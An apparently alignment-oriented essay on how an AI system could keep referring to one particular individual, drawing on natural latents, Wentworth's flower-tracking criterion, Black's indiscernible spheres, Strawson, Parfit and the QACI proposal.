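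In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Wentworth and Lorell conjecture that the types of concept people express in words include all the basic data structures that are natural in our world. If they are right, names and pronouns should give clues to some of these structures, but the models described so far deal with nouns, adjectives and some verbs. Richer theories may also keep some of the framework's assumptions. For example, *Condensation and Relevance* notes that Eisenstat's theory, like natural latents, starts from a few "given variables" that the agents already agree on.

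### When no small part is enough

Critics have also objected that redundancy fails for many ordinary kinds when the observables are an object's small parts. You can't tell from a single atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog, because an atom in the same state could be part of a cat or an elephant. Information is synergistic if several variables provide it together but no smaller set of them does. For example, whether two fair coins match is one bit of information, but seeing only one coin doesn't help you predict whether they match.

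A head, a paw or a strand of DNA is enough to recognise a dog, so dogs are not a pure case of synergy. The number of atoms needed also varies. As Ruthenis points out, a sample that contains a strand of DNA can be far smaller than one scattered across the body.

The framework's developers have accepted that everyday concepts need a different condition. Requiring that every atom reveal the dog is too strong, and requiring only that the dog can be identified without any one atom is too weak. Requiring that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough doesn't work as it stands, because a message can be encoded so that any 2% of the pieces reveal it and a single piece reveals nothing. Such an encoding needs enormously complex pieces, so limiting their complexity might make the condition work.

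Ruthenis proposes a two-stage repair. First, atoms combine into features such as the shape of a skull, a strand of DNA or a bark, and each feature is synergistic over its parts. Second, "this is a dog" is redundant over the features, since any one of them is enough to infer it. The inference still requires knowing that the object is an ordinary animal, because a dog's head could belong to a statue.

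The repair requires considering every subset of the variables, and 100 variables have about 10³⁰ subsets. It also counts some information twice. Two coins contain two bits between them, but a list of how each landed and whether they match would be counted as three. A commenter suggested requiring instead that the kind be recoverable from each group of atoms that is sufficient to recognise it. There is also no agreed measure of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that metrics vary between fields, but argues that they are all implicit attempts to measure the same division of information into unique, redundant and interaction-dependent parts.

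Descriptions of people can have the same structure as the coins. Being born on 4 March leaves more than 20 million candidates, being female leaves about 4 billion, and living in the village leaves 500. Together the three facts might identify Mia, but none does alone, so "which person this is" is not redundant over them. Ana doesn't need to combine such facts, because she can recognise Mia from her face, voice or footsteps.

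## Tracking one individual through time

Whenever Ana recognises Mia, she connects a new sighting with earlier ones. A latent over many sightings of one child can capture what is specific to that child, but someone first has to work out which sightings are of the same child, even though Mia moves, grows and changes clothes. Wentworth (2020) addressed this problem in a simpler setting in *Pointing to a Flower*, and his answer is the strongest argument so far that the framework can handle reference to a single thing.

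### The flower in the simulated garden

Wentworth imagines a computer simulation of a garden, detailed down to the molecules. At the start, a user draws a boundary around one flower. The task is to write code that follows this flower and can, at any later time, list the particles inside it or render a picture of it without the background. The code has to keep following the flower as it moves, blooms, wilts and replaces its molecules, and distinguish it from other flowers that look the same. The code may return an error once the flower has rotted away.

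The obvious rules all fail:

| What the rule counts as the flower | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The molecules inside the boundary at the start | Most of a flower's molecules turn over regularly |
| Whatever is inside the original boundary now | The flower might move |
| Whatever looks like the original flower | The flower might wilt, or another might look like it |
| An instance of a recurring pattern | There may be no other flowers |
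| A dense region continuous with the original one | Someone could dunk the flower in a bucket of water |
| Cells with matching DNA, and whatever is very close to them | A laboratory technique can expand the flower until its cells burst, and it is still the same flower |

Wentworth's own rule starts from the idea that an abstraction is a summary of the information that matters far away. He divides the simulation's variables into those inside the boundary (X), those far away (Y) and the noisy ones in between (Z). The noise in Z wipes out most of the detail in X, so Y depends on X only through some summary f(X). The boundary encloses a region at every moment, but the user draws only the first one.

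If the boundary follows the flower, f(X) has to include the flower's outer shape, because that shape affects air currents, insects and the eyes of anyone looking at it. The arrangement of the cells inside has almost no effect at a distance, so f(X) can leave it out. If the boundary stays fixed and the flower moves out of it, the flower later counts as far away. Its cells have kept much the same arrangement, so their positions at the start are strongly correlated with variables that are now in Y, and f(X) has to include all of that detail.

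Wentworth therefore proposes choosing a boundary that locally minimises the information in f(X), so that shifting the boundary slightly off the flower would increase that information. The rule doesn't rely on other flowers, particular molecules or the flower's appearance, and it doesn't require anyone to know the internal structure. Most people couldn't draw the veins of a flower outside their window, but they expect the pattern to be roughly the same today as yesterday.

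The proposal is still informal. Nobody has run it on a simulated flower, which would take a lot of computation, and Wentworth suggests trying it on a wave first. A wave also moves and changes shape, and the water in it changes from one moment to the next.

### What lasts from one time to another

Wentworth and Lorell later described a similar situation in terms of natural latents. They consider a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period, while the rest is scrambled until its later value is nearly independent of its earlier one. The stable part is then an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. Redundancy holds because it can be determined from either state, and mediation holds because nothing else connects the two.

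A gas has very few lasting features. According to *The Plan*, its energy, volume and number of particles soon summarise everything that could help any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent, predict its motion. A flower has many more lasting features, including the layout of its veins and the arrangement of its cells.

To see how this helps with tracking, suppose each flower carries a signature of 40 bits. The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and signatures of different flowers are unrelated. Between Monday and Tuesday each bit flips with probability 0.01, and everything else about the flower is fresh noise each day. Let X₁ be Monday's data on the flower, X₂ Tuesday's data on the same flower, and Λ Monday's signature.

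Mediation holds exactly, because the rest of Monday's data gives no further information about Tuesday's. Monday's data also determine Λ exactly. Tuesday's data leave some doubt about each bit:

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

Over 40 bits, this gives a redundancy error of about 3.2 bits, and the two days' data share the remaining 36.8. By the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent, any latent that an AI system uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂ must determine Λ to within 3.2 bits.

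If the tracker mistakenly switches to another flower on Tuesday, the two days' data share no information. Tuesday's data leave all 40 bits of Λ uncertain, and the only exact natural latent is a constant.

The same numbers illustrate Wentworth's criterion. Suppose there are two flowers, A and B, and the user draws the boundary around A on Monday. Excluding the outer shape, which affects distant things anyway, the inside of the boundary shares the following amounts of information with everything outside it.

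| Where the boundary is on Tuesday | Information f(X) must contain |
|---|---|
| Around A | 0 bits |
| Around the patch of air that A has left | 36.8 bits |
| Around B | 73.5 bits |

Switching to B costs twice as much as losing A, because it separates each flower from its own past.

A tracker could also compare signatures directly. Two unrelated signatures differ in 20 places on average, while one flower's signatures on consecutive days differ in only 0.4 on average. If the tracker accepts up to three differences, it will reject the right flower less than once in a thousand times and accept any given wrong flower about once in a hundred million.

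The natural latents theorem cannot identify the same flower across days by itself, because defining X₂ as Tuesday's data on that flower already assumes the identification. If the observables were instead the whole garden's state on each day, the natural latent would contain every flower's signature without singling any of them out. Wentworth's boundary criterion picks out which of Tuesday's data belong with Monday's flower.

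### Which regions can be tracked

Commenters on *Pointing to a Flower* looked for things that people can point at but the criterion would miss. One suggested "this cubic metre of air". Wentworth replied that it isn't clear where a particular cubic metre of air is five minutes later, since it could be the same volume of space, the same molecules, or the volume displaced by the wind. He gave a similar answer about the north half of a flower. A harder case is the seat of a chair made from one piece of plastic, and he tentatively suggested that people track the seat by its position in the chair.

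The criterion might also pick out too many objects. A flower minus one particular cell would presumably meet it, though nobody has a word for such a thing. Wentworth replies that people can follow such an object once someone has described it, so it is odd but well defined. A boundary could also reduce f(X) by weaving around every particle that touches the flower. To rule this out, he would add the complexity of the boundary to the information in f(X).

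Another commenter suspected that human brains recognise flowers by recurring patterns, so an approach based on internal structure would disagree with them. Wentworth answered that people use both, inferring a lasting hidden structure as the best explanation of the patterns they see. He also argued that a neural network trained to recognise flowers in images can tell two flowers apart only by how they look. The commenter he was answering replied that commercial tracking systems already use history and continuity, so they can tell twins apart. This seems right about the engineering, and it supports Wentworth's view that appearance alone is not enough.

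Determinism is a more serious problem, because the criterion measures information relative to somebody's uncertainty. If a superintelligence already knew the position of every cell at every time, it could learn nothing new about one variable from another, and f(X) would contain zero bits for any choice of boundary. Wentworth thinks such a mind should still be able to use the concept of a flower. He suggests that f(X) should also contain whatever is needed to predict the effects of interventions, such as someone moving a cell.

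Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, develops a formal account along these lines for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change by one fixed, deterministic rule. To test whether a later region continues an earlier one, Doubrovinski considers replacing the earlier region's contents with every possible alternative. For at least three quarters of these, a short program must be able to determine from the later region which replacement was made. A short program must also be able to find the later region, given the rule and the starting configuration. Without this second requirement, one could assemble a "descendant" cell by cell from wherever the information had ended up.

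### Growth and forgetting

Growth has little effect on a latent that holds what a thing was like earlier. If the flower gains another 20 bits of structure by Tuesday, Monday's signature is as easy to recover as before. Loss matters, however, and small losses accumulate. If each bit of the signature has a 0.01 probability of flipping each day, neighbouring days always share 36.8 bits, but later days share less and less information with the first.

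| Days since the start | Bits shared with the first day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 22.3 |
| 50 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.01 |

After 200 days, comparing the flower with its original signature would no longer help to identify it, even though tracking it from one day to the next was easy. *The Telephone Theorem*, another of Wentworth's posts, generalises this. As a message passes through many steps, information about the original can't increase, and since it can't fall below zero, it must level off. Any information that survives in the long run must be almost perfectly conserved at each later step. A commenter noted that the theorem doesn't explain how to find the conserved quantities in a given system.

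The theorem allows for losses at every step if there is enough copying. Wentworth's example starts with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match it, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error, but the number of pieces doubles each time, so the errors increasingly cancel out in the average. However many rounds there are, the average length remains as good a guide to the original as a single piece cut directly from it. Living things benefit from similar copying. Mia's genome is in trillions of her cells, so a mutation in one barely affects what the cells have in common. Her memories of being five aren't copied this way, and she may lose most of them.

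Theories that base personal identity on memory have long faced this problem. The philosopher Thomas Reid described an old general who remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If being the same person just meant remembering, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general wouldn't be the boy. That contradicts the transitivity of identity, since if the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, the general must be the boy. Remembering isn't transitive, and neither is sharing a large amount of information.

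Two information-theoretic accounts of individuality differ on this point. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) defines individuals as collections of parts that carry information from their past into their future. It suggests checking whether an organism is still the same one by whether it passes forward close to the maximum possible information. The flower passes this check from one day to the next but fails it over 100 days. Doubrovinski instead measures a history by its largest single step. The size of a step is the length of the shortest program that converts the region's old contents into the new, or of the shortest program that does the reverse, whichever is longer. A region's contents can therefore change completely over a history in which every step is small.

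On the worst of 200 days, about three bits of the flower's signature will typically flip. Specifying which three takes about 13 bits, while jumping to an unrelated flower would take about 40. Any limit comfortably between these figures lets the tracker follow the flower for as long as it lives without allowing it to switch. Unlike redundancy, this measure also assigns many bits to sudden growth, because the new contents don't follow from the old.

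However, requiring a history to use only short programs is not enough. Doubrovinski proves that if the starting object is simple, such a history can run anywhere, even through empty space, because a short program can produce the contents of any region. Only the tests with interventions exclude these histories. If the object is too complex to compress, a history that uses only short programs can lose the object's information only gradually, so it would take a long time to drift into empty space. A simple object like a blank wall would therefore be harder to track by its contents than Mia.

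### Ships and bacteria

Shipwrights repair the ship of Theseus by replacing one plank at a time until none of the originals remain. The usual puzzle is whether it is still the same ship. In a harder version, someone collects the old planks and builds another ship from them, so two ships have a claim to be the original.

A commenter on *Pointing to a Flower* took Wentworth's method to imply that the repaired ship in the easy version is the same ship, and asked about the harder version and a dividing bacterium. Wentworth replied that both of these have more than one locally minimal boundary. The grain of the wood goes with the old planks, while the exact positions of the nails and boards may stay with the repaired ship. The right boundary depends on which information someone needs at a distance. If the builders reproduced the ship down to its molecules, all its information would carry over,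 and Wentworth thinks the method would then unambiguously identify it as the same ship.

The easy version also depends on what happens to the old planks. If the shipwrights burn them, following the repaired ship requires almost no extra information. If they stack them in a yard, the planks' grain holds information about the ship's past that is now outside the boundary, and f(X) has to include it.

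Suppose a bacterium with the 40-bit signature divides, and each bit flips independently in each daughter with probability 0.01. Each daughter then shares 39.6 bits with the mother on average, so the two have equal claims to be her. They can't both be her, because they are two different bacteria.

| What the boundary encloses after division | Information f(X) must contain |
|---|---|
| Both daughters | 0 bits |
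| One daughter | 36.8 bits |
| Neither daughter | 39.1 bits |

The total is lowest for a boundary around the whole family. The user's drawing prevented a similar merger of flowers A and B because it left B outside the boundary from the start, but here neither daughter was outside. Wentworth requires only a local minimum, so the boundary around one daughter may still qualify. That depends on which changes to a boundary count as small, which he doesn't define.

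Inheritance causes a similar difficulty in everyday cases. A commenter on Wentworth's work considered counting a later thing as Alice if it is the same type of thing as Alice, she directly caused it, and her earlier state largely determines its state. The commenter then noticed that Alice's newborn child would probably count as Alice under this test.

Doubrovinski arranges individuals in a family tree in which they can split and merge, so the account does not have to pick one successor as the original. For one simple rule on a square grid, Doubrovinski proves that a square region with sides q cells long splits into four separate individuals within q steps. This history can be described completely without calling any of the four the original. But someone who had wanted the original to be safe would still have to decide what that wish requires after the split.

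Another commenter argued that whether something is the same flower depends on why someone is tracking it, and that a program should recognise such cases and decline to answer. Wentworth distinguished having no unique answer from having no correct method. His method gives several answers mostly in cases where people also hesitate, which he took as a sign that it was working.

### A village with entirely new members

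A group can outlast all its members. Suppose Ana's village always has 500 people. Each year the five who have been there longest die or leave, and five others arrive. Resident lists from consecutive years share 495 names, but lists a century apart share none. The resident list is therefore a good latent from one year to the next but not across a century.

Other things may last, such as the village's festival, dialect and rules about the common pasture. Hundreds of people know each of these, and copying protects them, as it does with the pieces of string. A newcomer who learns the festival songs from many neighbours will usually correct one neighbour's mistake.

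Krakauer and colleagues want their theory to cover cases like this. Most workers in an ant colony never reproduce, and the ants are not always in one place, but the colony persists and adapts. In their account, an individual can contain other individuals, and individuality comes in degrees. A village could then count as an individual, though perhaps to a lesser degree than Mia.

But the lasting features of a village can end up in different places. Suppose all the villagers move together to the next valley, taking their songs and pasture rules with them, and strangers buy the empty houses. The streets, the bridge and the name on the map stay behind. Both places carry a lot of information from the old village, and a person who wanted it to survive might care about either. They would have to decide which one they meant before an AI system could act on their wish, even if the system had tracked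 every person and building without error.

A shared purpose might also last. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as a single agent if viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Any behaviour is rational for an agent that is indifferent to everything, so the paper counts a group's agency as trivial unless its behaviour also changes with circumstances. A village that repairs its bridge after every flood, whoever is on the council, might count as a non-trivial agent. The definition takes the group's members as given, so it can't establish that today's village is the same one as a century ago, but the goal of keeping the bridge open could be part of what connects them.

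### The property and its bearer

Suppose the tracking has worked, and Λ is Mia's genome or some other lasting signature. The signature is a property of Mia rather than Mia herself, and another child could have had it, as with the descriptions in Kripke's modal argument. The wish that "whoever has signature 0110… should be safe" is therefore de dicto, while Ana's wish is de re. Identical twins have almost the same genome, and an exact copy of Mia would share any signature Mia has.

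A defender can reply that Wentworth's method outputs a boundary, not just a signature. The boundary is the region that one flower or one girl occupies from moment to moment. This comes much closer to picking out a particular individual, because a twin with the same genome occupies a different region. On this view, the signature is just evidence for finding where the boundary goes next.

This is a good reply for tracking, but accepting it means giving up part of the claim that translation is guaranteed. The theorem guarantees a function between two agents' latents, but not between the boundaries that determine X₁ and X₂. It assumes the agents already agree on X₁ and X₂. If Ana's X₂ is today's data on Mia and the system's X₂ is today's data on Zoe, that assumption is false.

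A lasting signature also leaves out most of what Ana wants for Mia. Mia's safety can change within a minute, so it isn't something that yesterday's data and today's share. A wooden chair shows how to combine lasting and momentary information. Its shape is a natural latent over time, since any day's data reveal it. Its position is a natural latent over its parts at one moment, since anyone who knows the shape and the position of one leg can tell roughly where the rest is. For Mia, the system would similarly need a lasting latent to connect its data on her from day to day, and others for her condition at each moment.

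### Who draws the first boundary

Wentworth's method is a way to keep referring to the flower once a user has picked it out by drawing a boundary around it. It depends on the user for that first step. Commenters raised a version of this problem by pointing out that a petal is an object too. Wentworth agreed that a boundary around a petal would also be locally minimal, and said that the starting boundary has to cover the flower to show which object the user means.

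He argues that the drawing can be rough because few regions can be tracked at all, so the code can move from an imprecise boundary to the nearest local minimum. If the garden contains 1,000 trackable objects, choosing one takes about 10 bits, far fewer than describing every cell in the flower. Pointing therefore needs much less information, though it still needs some unless there is only one object to choose.

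Krakauer and colleagues want to infer boundaries from measurements instead of drawing them, so that visitors to another planet could identify its individuals without knowing in advance what kind of life to expect. Doubrovinski also avoids choosing a starting region by considering all regions at once, which gives a nested structure of individuals. If these methods work, Ana and the AI system could each build the same catalogue of everyone in the village, with a complete history for each person.

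Ana would still have to indicate which entry is Mia. She could give a description, but it would again pick out whoever happens to fit it. She could also point at Mia across the playground, but which child she is pointing at depends on where she is standing.

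## Exact duplicates and the extra information that tells them apart

A description can't single out one person if two people fit it equally well. Suppose a machine copies Mia molecule for molecule while she sleeps, and two girls wake in identical rooms. Both remember yesterday's singing practice, and both ask for Ana. An AI system has a complete description of each girl as she is now, but no record of which one came out of the machine. Ana wants Mia to be safe, and the system has to work out which girl is Mia.

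The descriptions alone can't settle it. Call the girls a and b:

1. The system's model stays the same if a and b trade places in it, because each has the same qualities and the same relations to everything else.
2. A rule stated only in qualities and relations, without names, therefore gives the same answer for a as for b.
3. So the rule selects both girls or neither.

If there are n duplicates and any two of them can trade places, such a rule selects all n or none. Picking out one takes another log₂ n bits, or 1 bit for two girls. These bits must also carry information about which girl Ana means. If the system chose by flipping a coin, it would choose Mia only half the time.

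New differences between the girls don't necessarily help the system identify Mia. If one girl catches a cold, "the girl with the cold" picks her out. But if the system thought each girl equally likely to catch it, learning who has the cold gives it no information about which one is Mia. The argument therefore requires only that the model's probabilities be symmetric, meaning that P[data on a, data on b] stays the same when a and b are swapped.

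### Black's two spheres

The best-known source of this argument is the philosopher Max Black's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952), in which two imaginary speakers debate whether two things could have all their properties in common. One speaker thinks they could, and describes a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile across, with the same temperature and colour. Whatever is true of one sphere, including its distance from a sphere just like itself, is true of the other.

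When his opponent begins a reply with "Consider one of the spheres, a", Black's speaker asks which one. The opponent finds this silly, since nobody who is told to take any book off a shelf asks "Which?" The speaker replies that a person at a shelf can reach for a book, but this universe contains nobody to reach for a sphere. Similarly, someone who wants to name a spider in the garden must first catch one or describe it uniquely. He compares his opponent to mathematicians who thought that the Axiom of Choice, which asserts that certain selections exist, would let them select something without a criterion.

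The opponent then suggests that the spheres are at least in different places. The reply is that, in this universe, the only reason to call the places different is that different spheres occupy them. A traveller could arrive and name the sphere on the left Castor, but that would change the universe by adding an observer, and the sphere is on the left only relative to that observer. "The sphere a traveller would name first" doesn't identify either sphere in advance, just as "the first daisy a child would pick" doesn't identify a daisy on a lawn no child has visited.

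A symmetric universe can be more complex than that. Black's speaker imagines one in which everything on one side of a plane has a double on the other, including the Battle of Waterloo. The opponent objects that one of the two Napoleons would have his heart on the right. Black's speaker switches to symmetry about a central point, but in three dimensions this also swaps left and right. Symmetry under a half-turn about an axis would answer the objection, because both Napoleons would have their hearts on the left.

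Some philosophers reply that sphere a has a property that the other sphere lacks, namely being identical to a. Elgin argues in *The Triviality of the Identity of Indiscernibles* that nobody can state this property. If "a" refers ambiguously to both spheres, "identical to a" is ambiguous too. If "a" refers to just one of them, something must make it refer to that one, and whatever does so also distinguishes the spheres, so they were not indiscernible.

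There may still be a fact about which sphere is which, even if nobody can express it. *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity* (Adams 1979) asks whether the world consists only of qualitative facts, or whether "thisness", being this particular thing, is also fundamental. Adams is inclined to accept thisness. Part of the case for it is that two almost identical spheres are clearly possible. A slight change in the colour or chemistry of one shouldn't make it impossible for there to be two, so two exactly identical spheres should also be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view, haecceitism, on which two siblings could have exchanged their entire roles in life without any qualitative difference to the world. Even if haecceitism is true, it doesn't help the AI system find Mia, because a fact that makes no qualitative difference doesn't affect the system's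 data.

### How the missing bit enters the theorem

The premises of the natural latents theorem already contain this extra bit, so the theorem does not guarantee a translation between Ana and the system without it. Suppose each girl either has a fever all day or is well all day, with probability ½ and independently of the other. A nurse fills in a chart for each girl in the morning and another in the evening, and everything on the charts apart from the fever is unrelated noise. Ana and the system each choose two observables.

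| | Ana | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Mia's morning chart | The copy's morning chart |
| X₂ | Mia's evening chart | The copy's evening chart |
| Probability that both charts show a fever | ½ | ½ |
| Probability that neither chart shows a fever | ½ | ½ |
| Natural latent | Whether Mia has a fever | Whether the copy has a fever |

Each latent is exactly natural over its own pair of charts, but the two latents share no information. The probabilities also match, so Ana and the system seem to agree on the observables. If Ana asks the system for the value of its latent and uses it as the value of her own, she will be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

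Wentworth and Lorell assume that X₁ is the same variable for both agents, so this isn't a counterexample. But in a symmetric case, comparing the agents' predictions couldn't reveal that they were using different variables for X₁. With n girls, it takes log₂ n bits to match Ana's X₁ to the system's, and the theorem's error terms don't include those bits.

Ana and the system could avoid the problem by pooling the charts. Let X₁ be the set of morning charts in no particular order, and X₂ the set of evening charts. Both agents can agree on these observables without knowing which girl is which. The natural latent is the number of girls with a fever, which contains 1.5 bits. This number translates perfectly between the agents, but on the half of days when exactly one girl is ill, it doesn't reveal whether she is Mia. The system could treat both girls if it had enough medicine, but with only one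 dose it would need that missing bit.

### Strawson's duplicated region

P. F. Strawson found the same difficulty in ordinary conversation. Bayne (2005) explains in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound* that Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) starts from how a hearer works out which particular thing a speaker means. Someone might say that a man and a boy were standing by a fountain and that the man had a drink. The hearer knows that "the man" is the one in the story, but not which man in the world he is. Strawson calls this story-relative identification.

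Adding detail to a description cannot rule out a double who also fits it. A lecture handout, *Transcendental response* (2022), illustrates this with Gustav Mahler. Someone might identify him as the Austrian composer who wrote the Sixth Symphony, married Alma Mahler and died in 1911. If another region of the universe matched this one closely enough, someone there would fit the same description.

Strawson answers that descriptions must eventually connect with something the speaker and hearer can perceive and point to. Pointing gives them a shared reference point and shared directions in space, and everything else has a unique relation to these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, a person can think of James I as the man who came to the throne in 1603 because they can count back from the present. Similarly, "the composer of that music now playing"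 refers to Mahler no matter what exists elsewhere, because "that music" is the music in this room.

Some descriptions, such as "the first dog born at sea", seem to guarantee without any pointing that at most one thing fits them. Strawson replies that speakers who couldn't relate this dog to their own surroundings would have no reason beyond general probability to think it existed. Bayne adds that a longer description is less likely to fit two things but more likely to fit nothing. In a perfectly duplicated universe, nothing would be the first dog born at sea, because two dogs would be born there at the same moment.

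Pointing doesn't remove the symmetry of a duplicated universe. If Ana's whole village has a double, then when she points at Mia and says "that girl", her double points at Mia's double and says the same words. Each refers to the girl in front of her, because pointing connects each speaker to her own surroundings. An AI system watching through a camera in Ana's playground shares Ana's surroundings, so it can see which girl she is pointing at. With only a transcript of her words and no connection to either village, it couldn't tell which girl they were about.

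### Whether a rich description is enough

The obvious reply is that nobody has ever met an exact duplicate of a person. A rich description can also contain far more than the 33 or so bits needed to single out one person. If it consists of 53 independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half of all people, the chance that anyone else matches is about one in a million. Strawson accepted something similar for everyday purposes. According to *Transcendental response*, he thought that knowledge of the context usually settles who is meant, but he wanted to explain why such imperfect knowledge is good enough.

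This reply answers the worry that two people will fit the description, but the description might also fit the wrong person or nobody. If the system records 53 facts about Mia and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a 41% chance that at least one is. In that case, a search for someone who matches every fact would almost certainly find no one. We could look for the best match and tolerate a few errors, but to call an entry an error, we must already have a standard other than the description for which girl it is supposed to describe.

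The handout's hardest case shows that the best match can be the wrong one. A listener hears a badly garbled performance of Mahler's Sixth Symphony and thinks of "the composer of that music". By coincidence, Brahms wrote a piece that sounds like the garbled version. Brahms fits what the listener hears better than Mahler does, but the listener still seems to be thinking about Mahler, whose symphony the orchestra is playing.

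Ana's concern works in the same way. Mia might cut her hair, lose a tooth and move house, and another girl might come to match the system's file better than Mia does. Ana would want the system to correct the file and would not transfer her concern to the other girl. A rich description therefore gives the system excellent evidence about whom Ana means, but it isn't the definition.

### Parfit and the value of a duplicate

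Parfit's work suggests another reply, that the missing information might not be worth having. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a machine that scans his body, destroys it, and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers Parfit's life and carries on with his plans. Parfit argues that this is about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the replica is strictly the same person.

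His main argument uses a case of division. Suppose surgeons could transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and either half alone could carry on his memories and character.

1. If only one half survived the operation, Parfit would survive as the person who received it.
2. If both halves survive, he can't be identical to both of the resulting people, because they are two different people, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other.
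3. So in this case he is neither of them, and strictly speaking he no longer exists.
4. But his relation to each of them contains everything that would have been enough for survival if the other half had failed, and a double success can't be as bad as death.
5. Therefore identity is not what matters in survival.

Parfit thinks that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, such as memories and intentions that persist over time. He thinks any cause of this continuity will do, including a scanner.

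The argument is about what people should want for themselves, but it could also apply to what they should want for those they love. If Ana cares about whoever continues Mia's psychology, both girls in the identical rooms qualify equally. She then has no further question that she would need the missing bit to answer. She should want both to be safe, and if there is only one dose of medicine, she has no reason to prefer one girl over the other.

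The information still matters in some cases. The copy is continuous with Mia because the machine made her from Mia, but a double in a distant region of the universe isn't, because nothing that happened to Mia caused the double's memories. So Parfit's argument gives Ana no reason to treat the distant girl as a continuation of her daughter, and Strawson's problem remains.

The two girls at home also become less alike from the moment they wake. After a year, each has her own friends, and saving one doesn't preserve what the other has become. If Ana has spent that year with one of them, Ana may have a reason to prefer that girl that she didn't have on the first morning, and the system will again have to distinguish between them.

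Many people would also reject the extension from the start, just as most of the children who were attached to their toys rejected copies of them in the copying-machine experiments. An AI system that assumed Parfit was right would be deciding this question for Ana. If it kept track of which girl was the original, it could serve Ana whichever view she took.

### Ways to supply the missing information

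There are several ways to connect a word or variable with one particular thing. A useful way to test them is to ask what each one does if the village has an exact duplicate far away.

| Method | Source of the extra information | Result if the village has a distant duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Space-time coordinates | An agreed origin and directions | Picks out one girl once someone has fixed the origin by pointing |
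| Causal chain from a naming | The history behind a speaker's use of the name | Leads each speaker to the girl in their own village |
| Physical token | An object or recording connected with one girl | Works for whoever has access to the token |
| Shortest formal description | The coding language and any data supplied | May find both girls, or choose by an accident of the coding |

Coordinates require little information, about 49 bits for one square metre of the Earth's surface and about 32 for one second in a century. But even coordinates, which look the most objective, depend on the kind of pointing that Strawson described, because space has no natural origin and people refer to points through their own relation to them. Elgin discusses Tim Maudlin's example of a universe in which all matter sits three metres north of where it actually is. Maudlin can say that his desk is "here", but he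 cannot state a position in space itself that would distinguish the two universes. Coordinates also pick out a place at a time, and the system must then track whoever was there.

In a causal chain of the kind Kripke described, the information that tells two bearers of a name apart is in the name's history, so a system that sees only the word may not have it. *Transcendental response* notes that two people can share a name and that names can become corrupted or swapped. A system with data about two people named Mia has to find out which one a given use of the name traces back to.

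Physical tokens include a hospital bracelet, a recording of Mia's voice, and the boundary that Wentworth's user draws around a flower. A recording contains far more detail than a name, and it came from one particular girl. But the system must now identify the token itself, which is the same kind of problem. Digital recordings make this harder because exact duplicates of files are common.

The most formal method is to replace pointing with the shortest computer program that takes a complete model of the world and returns the thing in question. Such a program could choose between Black's spheres by returning whichever comes first in the computer's memory. But that order depends on the encoding, and someone else could encode the same universe with the spheres the other way round. Like the coin flip, choosing by memory order picks one sphere without any connection to the one somebody meant.

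### QACI and the location of one file

The most detailed attempt at formal location is QACI, the "question-answer counterfactual interval", which Tamsin Leake proposed as a way to give a very powerful AI a safe goal. The plan refers to one particular person at a computer, who receives a file containing a question and later saves a file containing an answer, so that nobody has to write down human values. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

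Natural latents work best for kinds, but *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* treats a kind as a harder target than a particular instance. Making an AI maximise diamonds would require a definition of "diamond" that still works when the AI's model of physics changes. QACI only needs to find particular pieces of data that are causally connected with a human. The AI never needs a definition of "human" or "good", because the person who writes the answer can supply whatever is missing.

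But the formula must then find the right file. Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* describes this task as making the problem refer to the right person in the right world. The AI may be uncertain both about what exists and about where it is within what exists. If every possible computation exists, as the dialogue allows, all of this uncertainty becomes uncertainty about location, and finding the right universe is part of the same problem as finding the right file.

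The formal version, by Leake and Persson, works roughly as follows:

1. Take a possible universe, given by a starting state and rules for what happens next, and consider its later states.
2. Consider every pair of programs (f, g). The program f splits a state of the universe into the file's contents and everything else. The program g puts them back together.
3. Keep a pair only if f finds the actual question file, and if g can insert any other contents of the same length, leave everything else as it was, and have f read the new contents back correctly.
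4. Give each surviving pair a weight that is larger for simpler and faster programs.
5. Use g to replace the question, run the universe forwards, and search for the answer file by the same method.

The third step ensures that f and g locate a place where the data could have been different. A program that printed the question from its own memory would fail this step because it would not respond to new contents.

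Leake and Persson suggest a definition that strongly favours simplicity, dividing a program's contribution by four for each extra bit of length. They also divide the weight of a location by the programs' total running time. To avoid penalising the same information repeatedly, they let several searches share a hint, such as how to read the memory of a particular laptop from the physics of the world. With that hint, each search needs to specify only a date and a range of memory.

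The result is a set of weighted hypotheses, for example 40% that the file is in one place and 25% that it is in another. The symmetry argument appears in QACI when a laptop holds two copies of the question and their addresses are equally simple, because the formula then gives both copies equal weight.

Exact duplicates on a larger scale are less of a problem for QACI than for Ana. If the whole village had a distant double, each copy of the person would receive the same question in the same circumstances, and their answers would have the same probabilities. It wouldn't matter which copy the formula found, because QACI depends only on the answer, not on who gives it.

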